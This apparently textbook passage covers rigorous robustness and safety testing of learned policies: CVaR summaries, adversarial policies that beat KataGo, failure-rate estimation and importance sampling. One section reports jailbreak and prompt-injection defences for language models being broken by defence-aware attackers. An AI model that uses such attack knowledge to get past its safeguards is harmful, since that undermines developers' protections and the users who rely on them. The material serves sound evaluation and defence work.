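A tester may not need to search a full grid of settings. Andam and colleagues also tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations, using Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA policies. None found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger searches came closer. The comparison covered only this kind of attack and this defence.

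A large number of tested configurations can also mislead readers about how strong a test is. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) introduce a software library for testing policies and use it to evaluate 192 combinations of attacks and defences. All the attacks choose a false observation to mislead the policy at the current step. None learns to forgo damage now in order to cause more later, so the 192 combinations may still be a weaker test than one well-trained adversary. The library does address the difficulty of reproducing or comparing claims of robustness, which arises because most research groups write their own attacks and choose their own settings.

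### Mean, minimum and conditional value at risk

With hundreds of attackers, the tester has hundreds of returns to summarise. The mean hides rare disasters, while the minimum depends on a single attacker. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages the results over the worst given fraction of cases. If the tester sorts n returns from lowest to highest, R_(1) to R_(n), and averages the worst fraction α of them, then

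$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha n$$

where we assume that αn is a whole number. With α = 1 this is the mean, and with α = 1/n it is the minimum.

Here are made-up results for three versions of the hospital robot, each tested against ten attackers:

| Version | Returns under ten attackers | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 30, 90, 95, 95, 96, 97, 97, 97, 98 | 80 | 17.5 | 5 |
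| B | 45, 46, 47, 60, 60, 62, 65, 70, 70, 75 | 60 | 45.5 | 45 |
| C | 35, 65, 68, 72, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78, 80 | 70 | 50 | 35 |

The best version depends on the summary statistic. Version A has the highest mean, although two of the ten attackers nearly ruin its performance. Version B has the highest minimum, which depends only on its single worst result, and version C has the best CVaR.

One reason to use the minimum return is that an intruder could train many attackers and keep the best one. But the lowest of 2,328 measured returns may be low partly by chance, and an intruder with less time may never find that attacker. Andam and colleagues recommend averaging over a small fraction α of the most damaging attackers where rare failures are unacceptable, and a larger fraction where they matter less. In their comparison on Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when they averaged over the most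 damaging 2% of attackers or fewer, and worse when they averaged over more.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the tester includes. Suppose we add ten useless attackers to the test of version A, each leaving its return at 100. The worst 20% now consists of four results, and their average rises from 17.5 to 55, although the robot is no safer. Only the minimum stays the same, at 5. Because a CVaR over attackers depends on the tester's choices, it isn't a forecast of how often harm will occur.

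The tester has to summarise the episodes under each attacker too. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attacker and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but for some systems those outliers include the accidents a tester needs to count. If an attacker made the hospital robot fall on 200 of 1,000 trips, the interquartile mean would exclude every fall and come out at a perfect 100. With a return of −41 for each fall, the ordinary mean would be about 72. Taking the minimum over attackers would not reveal these falls if the tester had already discarded them.

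### Average skill and exploitability

The attackers discussed so far falsify observations. An adversary may also be another participant in the task, such as a driver, trader or game opponent, who can influence the system only by acting in the same environment. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures how badly such an opponent could beat a policy.

Let u(σ, π) be the opponent's expected payoff when it plays σ against the policy π. Let v be the payoff that the opponent could still get if π were the best possible policy. The exploitability of π is

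$$e(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability differs from average skill. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so that v = 0. A program that always plays rock wins 90% of its games in a tournament where nine out of ten opponents always play scissors. But its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because an opponent who always plays paper beats it every time. A program that chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

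In large games, nobody can compute the maximum over all opponents. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. If a game favours neither side and the adversary wins 97% of its games and loses the rest, its victim's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such adversaries against simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, in which policies improve by playing against versions of each other. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% of the steps in the original training. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not the internals of its network.

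The original blocker won 47% of games and the new one won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observations of its opponent with a fixed, normal starting position. The runner then beat the new blocker in 99% of games, but the original blocker's win rate against it rose to 78%. The new blocker had therefore been winning mainly by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically obstructing it.

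Strange behaviour alone was not enough to expose the runner's weakness. Opponents that moved at random or stayed motionless won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo tasks. A tester who had tried only the original blocker, a random one and a motionless one would have found no hint of the weakness.

The attack worked better in some cases than in others. In sumo between humanoids, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

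Training the victims further against the adversary protected them from that adversary. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained victims and found another adversary that beat them, this time by physically getting in their way.

### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to bad players

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so the weakness might disappear as policies improve. Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any human, the adversary can only place stones or pass, and the programs are trained by trying to beat an opponent.

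In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that examines possible continuations. The attackers could run the network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. They trained their adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which let it specialise in beating that one opponent.

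Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so KataGo would have seemed safe if the test had ended there.

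The researchers trained another adversary against the version of KataGo with the new rule. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players.

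More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it isn't a generally strong player, because human amateurs can beat it. No single ranking by strength can describe these results, so we can't tell how exploitable a program is from its rating against ordinary opponents. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness, so thousands of ordinary games can be a weaker test of a program than one opponent trained to beat it.

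A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. An attacker may therefore need no access to the system once someone else has found a weakness in a copy of it.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

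In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a program with this defence. The retrained adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

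Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a cycle of attack and defence. They trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did:

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
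|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% result came from an adversary that used a new trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries each captured rings of a slightly different shape. A human can defend against all these shapes with almost equal ease, but KataGo's defence against one shape did not carry over to the next.

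The nine-round program shows most clearly how a test can mislead. With enough search, it beat all eight earlier adversaries and lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had trained against. A tester could have presented those games as a trial against eight learned, defence-aware attackers, even though the developer had used the same attackers for training. The new adversary that won 81% of games was trained without the intermediate versions of KataGo, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

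The third defence changed the type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's design, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never learn about positions that such opponents don't create.

The defences did make attacks harder. Adversaries won less often when the defended programs searched more, and Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary took more computation per percentage point of win rate than the original attack had. They think that much more defensive training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. They also note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the adversaries' win rates can't be applied to robots or cars.

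If defences mainly make attacks harder, a tester can report how hard an attack is instead of calling a system robust or not. Tseng and colleagues propose three related measures: whether an opponent can make the system commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and how well the system can overcome its weaknesses by using more computation on each decision.

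### Published defences for language models

Adversaries write some of the text that language-model agents read. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. Developers often use a fixed collection of known attacks to test defences against both.

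In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-examined 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. When Nasr and colleagues used attackers who knew the defence and had considerable resources, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. A defence that fails against such attackers may still stop someone who reuses an old attack, but a near-zero success rate on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't support a claim about attackers who know the defence.

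Tests that use fixed attacks can also rank defences wrongly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist prompt injection. On the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B, the method that did better against fixed attacks did worse against a defence-aware attacker, which succeeded in 57.4% of cases against that method and 37.0% against the other. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods brought the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but neither withstood the defence-aware attacker.

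Even the lower of those two rates can be serious for an agent that faces the same attacker repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.37, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%.

An attack can be defence-aware and still be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 classifier defences whose developers had already tried to test them with defence-aware attacks. No single strategy would have been enough against all 13, and they conclude that such testing can't be fully automated. A large search over attack settings is still useful, but it covers only the kinds of attack that someone has already programmed. Finding a new kind may take a person who studies how the defence works.

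### What a test report should disclose

A tester can't show that the strongest attacker was among those tried, so readers need enough detail about the search to judge how thorough it was.

The report should state whether the attackers could only observe the policy's actions, or could also query it on inputs of their choice or read its parameters. It should also state whether they knew about the defence, could practise on a copy of the system, and could react during an episode.

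The search space consists of the kinds of attack, the settings of each kind and the range of values tried. Andam and colleagues complain that earlier studies often leave out the settings they tuned or the values they searched. Attackers that failed to learn belong in the report too. Running the same attackers on an undefended policy helps to identify the ones that failed. An attack that rarely succeeds without a defence, like BAGS with its default settings, can't show that a defence works.

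The budget includes the number of attackers, the computation used to train them and the number of episodes each one played. Testers can usefully report the training computation as a share of the victim's, as the Go studies do. A graph of the lowest return found so far against the number of attackers tried shows whether the search had levelled off. If the curve is still falling, the tester stopped too early, but a flat curve is weaker evidence that the tester tried enough attackers, because the search may have stopped producing new kinds.

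The report should give the minimum and CVaR at several values of α, and state how episodes were averaged under each attacker. These figures should come from attackers the developer did not use to train the policy or choose between versions of it.

A report on the hospital robot might then describe 300 learned attackers that could query the policy but not read its parameters. Each could falsify five position reports per trip by up to 10 cm. Against the most harmful attacker, the robot completed 94% of 1,000 trips. Against the most harmful 5% of attackers, it completed 95% on average. Adding the last 100 attackers lowered the minimum completion rate by less than one percentage point. These figures support a claim about intruders with similar knowledge and resources, but not about an intruder who has read the policy's parameters or who pushes a trolley into the robot's path.

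## Searching long episodes for rare failures

Many of the disturbances the hospital robot meets, such as a wet floor or a visitor stepping out of a lift, happen by chance. Most combinations of these are harmless, but the few that make the robot fall may be so rare that hundreds of ordinary trips include none of them. Testers therefore use programs that search simulated episodes for failures.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three safety validation tasks. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable of these sequences. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail in use.

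A program that is good at falsification may not show how often failures occur. Suppose one robot falls only if three visitors step in front of it within a second, which happens on one trip in a billion. Another falls whenever someone leaves the lift as the robot passes, which happens on one trip in 200. A good falsification program might find a fall for each robot within minutes. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it.

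Knowing the most likely failure isn't enough to estimate how often a system fails. If a robot's most likely accident has a probability of one in a million per trip, but 100,000 other accidents each have a probability of one in ten million, the robot fails on about 1% of its trips.

### What a clean record can support

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run ordinary episodes and count the failures. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

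$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A tester with 300 clean trips can therefore claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trips, and some safety standards require even lower rates. A single failure in n trips raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trips.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing 100 million faultless miles. The company would need about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one per 100 million miles.

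This calculation treats every mile as an independent trial, but miles driven on the same day share the same weather. Steps within an episode also share conditions. Suppose the hospital floor is wet on one day in five, and the robot falls on every trip it makes on a wet day. A tester sends it on three very long trips on different days, each with 10,000 decisions, and it never falls. Counting decisions as trials gives an upper bound of 3/30,000, or one failure in 10,000 decisions. This suggests a failure rate of at most 1% for an ordinary trip of 100 decisions, but the true rate is 20%. The test sampled the floor's condition only three times, and if the days are independent, the chance that all three were dry is 0.8³, or 51%.

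Whole episodes can share a cause, so 300 trips on one dry afternoon don't support a 1% bound either. The bound also assumes that disturbances occur at random, so it doesn't cover an intruder who waits for the robot to reach the stairs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Like the training of a learned adversary, it turns the search into a decision process, but it also rewards the search program for using probable disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop, which works like this:

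1. The tester lists the disturbances that chance controls, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other drivers, and uses data or expert judgement to give each one a probability.
2. At each step of a simulated episode, the search program chooses the disturbances. These are its actions.
3. The simulator applies the disturbances, lets the system respond, and reports how probable the disturbances were and whether the system has failed.
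4. The program receives a reward based on this report, and a reinforcement-learning method uses the reward to improve its later choices.

The reward has to favour failures over safe episodes and probable failures over improbable ones. If x_t is the disturbance at step t, a typical total reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\;-\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system fails}\\ \alpha+d & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

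The sum of logarithms is the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the most probable failure scores highest among the failures. The constant α penalises episodes that end safely. The miss distance d measures how close the system came to failing, for example the smallest gap between two aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses d to guide the search towards failure.

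Suppose the hospital also has a drone that carries blood samples between two buildings. On each flight it passes three gaps between rooftops, with an independent 0.01 chance of a gust at each. It crashes if it meets a gust at all three. With natural logarithms, this crash scores 3 × ln(0.01) = −13.8. A crash caused by disturbances with a probability of one in ten million would score −16.1, so the program ranks the gust crash higher.

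A calm flight scores 3 × ln(0.99) = −0.03 before the penalty. If the penalty is smaller than about 13.8, the program gets its best reward by never causing a crash. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) describe this danger in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The miss distance can help, but a useful measure of closeness may be hard to construct. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising situations and returns to them to explore further. In simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian, Go-Explore found failures without being given the distance between the two, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

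Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their program searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near misses, and they reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to look for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This comparison is useful for checking an update, because an update can introduce new kinds of failure even if it lowers the overall failure rate.

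The score of the best failure describes only one sequence of disturbances, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate. If disturbances are continuous, as wind speed is, p is a probability density, and the score isn't even the logarithm of a probability. Methods that search for single failures also tend to converge on one and leave others unexplored, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

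### Importance sampling

To estimate a very low failure rate with fewer runs, a tester can make dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(τ) is the normal probability of a trajectory and q(τ) is its probability in the altered simulator, each failure counts with weight p(τ)/q(τ):

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\text{ is a failure}],\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

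The drone crashes on one in a million flights (0.01³). If the tester raises the chance of a gust at each gap from 0.01 to 0.5, the drone meets all three gusts and crashes on one flight in eight. Weighting each crash by (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 gives a crash rate of 0.000008/8, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

With 1,000 of these altered flights, the tester would see about 125 crashes, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 8%. Reaching the same precision with ordinary flights would take about 143 million runs.

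The tester could make gusts certain. Every flight would then crash with a weight of one in a million, so a single run would give the exact answer if gusts were the only cause of crashes. If the drone could also crash in calm air, the altered simulator would never produce those crashes. The estimate is correct on average only if every possible failure has some chance of occurring under q.

Even when that condition holds, the estimate can look precise but be wrong. Suppose birds also bring down the drone on one flight in 100,000, and the tester raises the chance of gusts to 0.5 but leaves the chance of a bird unchanged. The true crash rate is 11 in a million. There is a 99% chance that no bird appears in 1,000 flights, in which case the tester will report about one in a million, with a standard error of 8% of that estimate. If a bird brings down the drone on a flight without gusts, that crash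 has a weight of (0.99/0.5)³, or about 7.8, and the estimate jumps to nearly 0.8%.

Clean runs are also harder to interpret in an altered simulator. Suppose the tester doesn't know what makes the drone crash and sees no crash in 1,000 altered flights. The 3/n bound on the crash rate in the altered simulator is 0.3%. But only about 125 of the altered flights were free of gusts, compared with 97% of real flights, so a crash could have a weight of up to 7.8. The bound on the real crash rate is therefore 2.3%, whereas 1,000 ordinary flights without a crash would have given a bound of 0.3%.

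### Why the weights fail over long episodes

In a sequential task, the weight is a product with one factor for each step. Delecki and colleagues show that everything the tester leaves alone cancels out, including the system's own policy, so only the disturbances remain:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{p(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the drone passes 100 gaps, and gusts at three particular gaps still make it crash. The tester doesn't know which three, so he raises the chance of a gust to 0.5 at all of them. One flight in eight still crashes, but each of the other 97 gaps now multiplies the weight by 0.02 if there is a gust and by 1.98 if there isn't. About half of them will have gusts, so a typical crash has a weight of around 10⁻⁷³.

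The estimate is still correct on average, because a crash with no other gusts would have an enormous weight. But the chance of no gusts at the other 97 gaps is about one in 10²⁹, so the tester will never see such a flight. He will calculate a crash rate of practically zero, even though the drone crashed on an eighth of its simulated flights.

Smaller changes cause the same problem more slowly. If p is the normal chance of a gust and q is the altered one, the average squared weight over H gaps is

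$$\Big(\frac{p^2}{q}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q}\Big)^{H}$$

When a tester makes disturbances more frequent to find rare failures, each episode is weighted by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered settings. The mean squared weight is 1 if the tester changes nothing. Raising the chance of a gust at each gap from 1% to 3% increases it to 3.9 over 100 gaps and about 850,000 over 1,000. Reijsbergen warns in a thesis on rare events that a poorly chosen sampling distribution can even produce infinite variance.

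The tester can reduce this problem by altering only the steps that matter. If he raised the chance of a gust only at the three dangerous gaps, the weight would be 0.000008 again. Delecki and colleagues' method learns which disturbances to favour in each state. In one test, random forces push a pendulum that a controller is meant to keep upright. The method learns to push the pendulum further in the direction it already leans, and it gives partial credit to near failures so that it can learn before it finds many real ones. In a sample of 200 ordinary runs, the pendulum never fell too far, while the trained method produced failures on both sides. On four simulated systems, its failure-rate estimates were more accurate than those of the comparison methods.

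A tester should also report how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights. If one run in 10,000 supplies half of the total, the estimate could change greatly with another set of runs. This check can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the runs.

### Predicting which episodes will fail

Uesato and colleagues avoided the long product by choosing only how an episode starts. The weight therefore has a single factor, for the starting conditions, however many steps follow. The disadvantage is that the tester can't steer events in the middle of an episode.

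Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the humanoid. The fully trained humanoid typically failed only once in 110,000 episodes, which gave the network too few examples to learn from. They therefore trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which failed more often.

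To find a failure, their program draws many starting conditions at random and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it draws starting conditions x with probability proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure, then weights the results. The table compares the program with random testing. The first two rows give medians over five policies, and the last two give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

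| Task and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, predicted starts | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate, predicted starts | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure took a median of 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took only 14 times fewer for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction is smaller because the program has to cover every kind of dangerous start to estimate the rate, but needs only one kind to find a failure.

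Random testing also made it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers identified the weaker versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on weak and strong versions of the policy failing in related ways. If the final policy has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low risk, and the estimated failure rate will then usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Replaying the starts that had caused failures in training took less effort, but it found no failures for one humanoid because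 the policy had learned to handle those starts.

### Traffic that drives dangerously at chosen moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) alter what happens during the episode by training the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in sharply. These cars follow a model of ordinary traffic built from recorded driving, except that selected cars depart from it at selected moments. The probabilities of these departures are known, so the tester can weight each crash correctly.

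Training such traffic is hard because most moments of driving are uneventful and contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In a preliminary experiment that aimed only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The program trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical program trained on all the data did not improve.

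In the basic simulation, the vehicle drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.0000158% of tests in ordinary traffic and 0.321% in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, a tester would need 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, a tester would need 1.7 million tests in ordinary traffic and 1,800 in the trained traffic.

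Feng and colleagues checked the weighted crash rates against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. At the crash rate they report, those tests would include only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could miss errors of a quarter or more in the overall rate, and larger errors in the rates for particular crash types.

One of their experiments shows that a better search for failures can give a worse estimate of the failure rate. In one version of the training, the traffic gathered its training data with the same policy it was learning. The crash rate rose substantially during training, but tests with the finished traffic underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate. Gathering the data with a separate, fixed policy avoided this.

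Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and added simulated cars to the data it received. They report that their crash-rate estimates reached 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and that ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million tests on each to reach the same precision. With so few tests, the estimate depends heavily on the trained traffic producing every important kind of crash. If the traffic rarely produces one kind, 156 tests will probably miss it, and the calculated precision won't show that it is missing.

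### Newer work on certifying a failure rate

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both searching for failures (falsification) and estimating their probability. It also covers formal methods for calculating which states a system can reach, and methods for monitoring the system in use. A talk at the programming conference JuliaCon (2025) applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors can mislead the controller that should keep them apart.

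*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) combines a mathematical model with testing. The method begins with a set of starting states from which the system is supposed to stay safe. An engineer may have calculated this set from a simplified model, so it can include states that are unsafe for the real system. The method uses importance sampling to concentrate tests where failure is likely, then puts a statistical guarantee on the probability of failure. A small enough probability can support certification of the set. Otherwise, the engineer has to calculate a more accurate set. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the steps as finding the likely failure region, targeting it and certifying the result.

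For the hospital robot, the set might contain all positions at least 40 cm from the stairs and all speeds below one metre per second. The guarantee would apply to that set and to the system used in the tests, so if the tests took place in a simulator, it would apply to the simulated robot.

### Failures that only the simulator has, and failures it lacks

A search program can find failures that occur only because of mistakes in the simulator. If simulated visitors never step aside, the program may trap the robot between two of them, although real people would move. If the simulator checks for contact only ten times a second, a fast trolley may end up inside the robot's arm between checks and knock the robot over from there. A developer who changes the robot to prevent such failures could make it worse at its real job.

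The tester can check these failures by replaying the same disturbances in a more detailed simulator or, if it is safe, on the real robot. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a related method, which finds failures in a simple simulator and then adapts them to a detailed one, because searching the detailed one directly would take too much computation. Replaying can't find failures that the original simulator leaves out.

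Feng and colleagues modelled the movements of other vehicles and the geometry of the road, but they note that a complete test would also include conditions such as the weather. A search that varies only other drivers' manoeuvres can't reveal that a car misreads lane markings in heavy rain. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate inside the simulator.

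The simulator may also include the right disturbances but give them the wrong probabilities. If the chance of a gust at each gap is 0.02 rather than the assumed 0.01, the drone crashes eight times as often as the tester thinks. Wrongly assuming that gusts are independent can do far more harm. Suppose gusts occur only on windy days, which make up 1% of the year, and on those days every gap has one. The chance of a gust at each gap is still 0.01, so the simulator would pass a check on each gap separately. But the drone crashes on 1% of its flights, 10,000 times the estimated rate. The tester can fix this by including the day's weather in the simulated state, but he will do so only if he knows that it matters.

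We can bound the effect of such errors. Suppose that at every step, whatever the state and action, the simulator's probability for any group of next states differs from the real one by at most η. If the starting states have the right probabilities, then

$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\le H\eta$$

For a trip of 100 decisions, the simulator would need η below one in 100 million to guarantee a failure rate accurate to within one in a million. Nobody could confirm this by observing the real robot, because ruling out a single unexpected event at that rate would take about 300 million observations. The bound is a worst case, since many simulator errors have no effect on failures. However, the tester needs some other reason to believe the remaining errors are harmless.

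If the robot completes 300 representative and independent real trips without failing, that supports a failure rate below 1%, however poor the simulator is. The tester can also use those trips to check the simulator's predictions of more common events, such as sudden stops or passing within 20 cm of a wall. If the simulator predicts 30 sudden stops and the robot makes 90, the simulator's estimate of much rarer falls deserves little trust. A matching count is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because a fall may have a cause that plays no part in ordinary sudden stops.

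## Systems and surroundings that change after the test

Suppose the hospital robot has completed its 300 real trips without a fall. It made those trips on new wheels, with one version of its software, in corridors arranged as they were that month. A year later, the wheels have worn, engineers have updated the software, and the staff have moved their trolleys to suit the robot. Each of these changes affects a different part of the earlier result.

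### Four kinds of change

The test measured a policy π in surroundings with transition probabilities p. Either can change afterwards:

| Change | Example | What differs from the test | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and environmental drift | Worn wheels, a dirty lens, a shinier floor | p, or the observations | The action that the policy chooses for a given observation |
| Update by the developer | New steering software | π | Measurements of the equipment and surroundings, such as the grip of the wheels |
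| Learning or stored memory | An agent keeps notes on earlier tasks | The response to the same input | Results for the memory that the system had during the test |
| Change caused by the system's decisions | Staff clear trolleys from the robot's usual route | p, because of π | Results for the surroundings as they were before the system arrived |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, counts sensor degradation, actuator failures and material fatigue as drift, and treats learning as drift inside the system. We could also count an agent's memory as part of the state. The policy then stays the same, but the test covered only one of many possible starting states.

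In the last row the corridor itself changes, unlike in the self-caused shift of a robot that drifts towards the wall.

Any of the four changes can cause the same rise in accidents. To find the cause, a tester can replay recorded observations through the system. If a deterministic system now chooses different actions, its software or memory has changed, and clearing the memory shows which of the two changed. If the actions are the same but the results are worse, the equipment or the surroundings have changed. Comparing the ward with a similar one that has no robot can then help show whether the robot caused the change.

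### A robot that fails with its policy unchanged

A robot that brakes from speed v on a level floor stops after a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where μ is the friction between wheels and floor and g is 9.81 m/s². With new wheels and μ = 0.6, a robot moving at 2 m/s stops in about 0.34 m. With worn wheels and μ = 0.3, it needs about 0.68 m. If the hospital requires it to stop within 0.5 m, the robot passes when new and fails when worn, although it brakes at the same moment in both cases. A replay of recorded observations would find nothing wrong.

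Solving the formula for μ, the coefficient of friction, shows that at 2 m/s the robot meets the requirement whenever μ is at least 0.41. This result remains useful as the wheels wear. The formula leaves out the delay before the brakes act, which the tester has to measure separately because a delay of 0.1 seconds would add 0.2 m to the stopping distance.

### Transition probabilities that vary over time

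A policy tested at several fixed settings of the transition probabilities, as with robust decision processes, may do worse when the setting varies between them. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a system has two states and earns a point whenever it stays in the same state. One setting always sends it to the first state, and the other always sends it to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, any fixed setting or fixed mixture of the two gives a return of at least about 5. If the settings alternate, the system changes state at every step and earns nothing.

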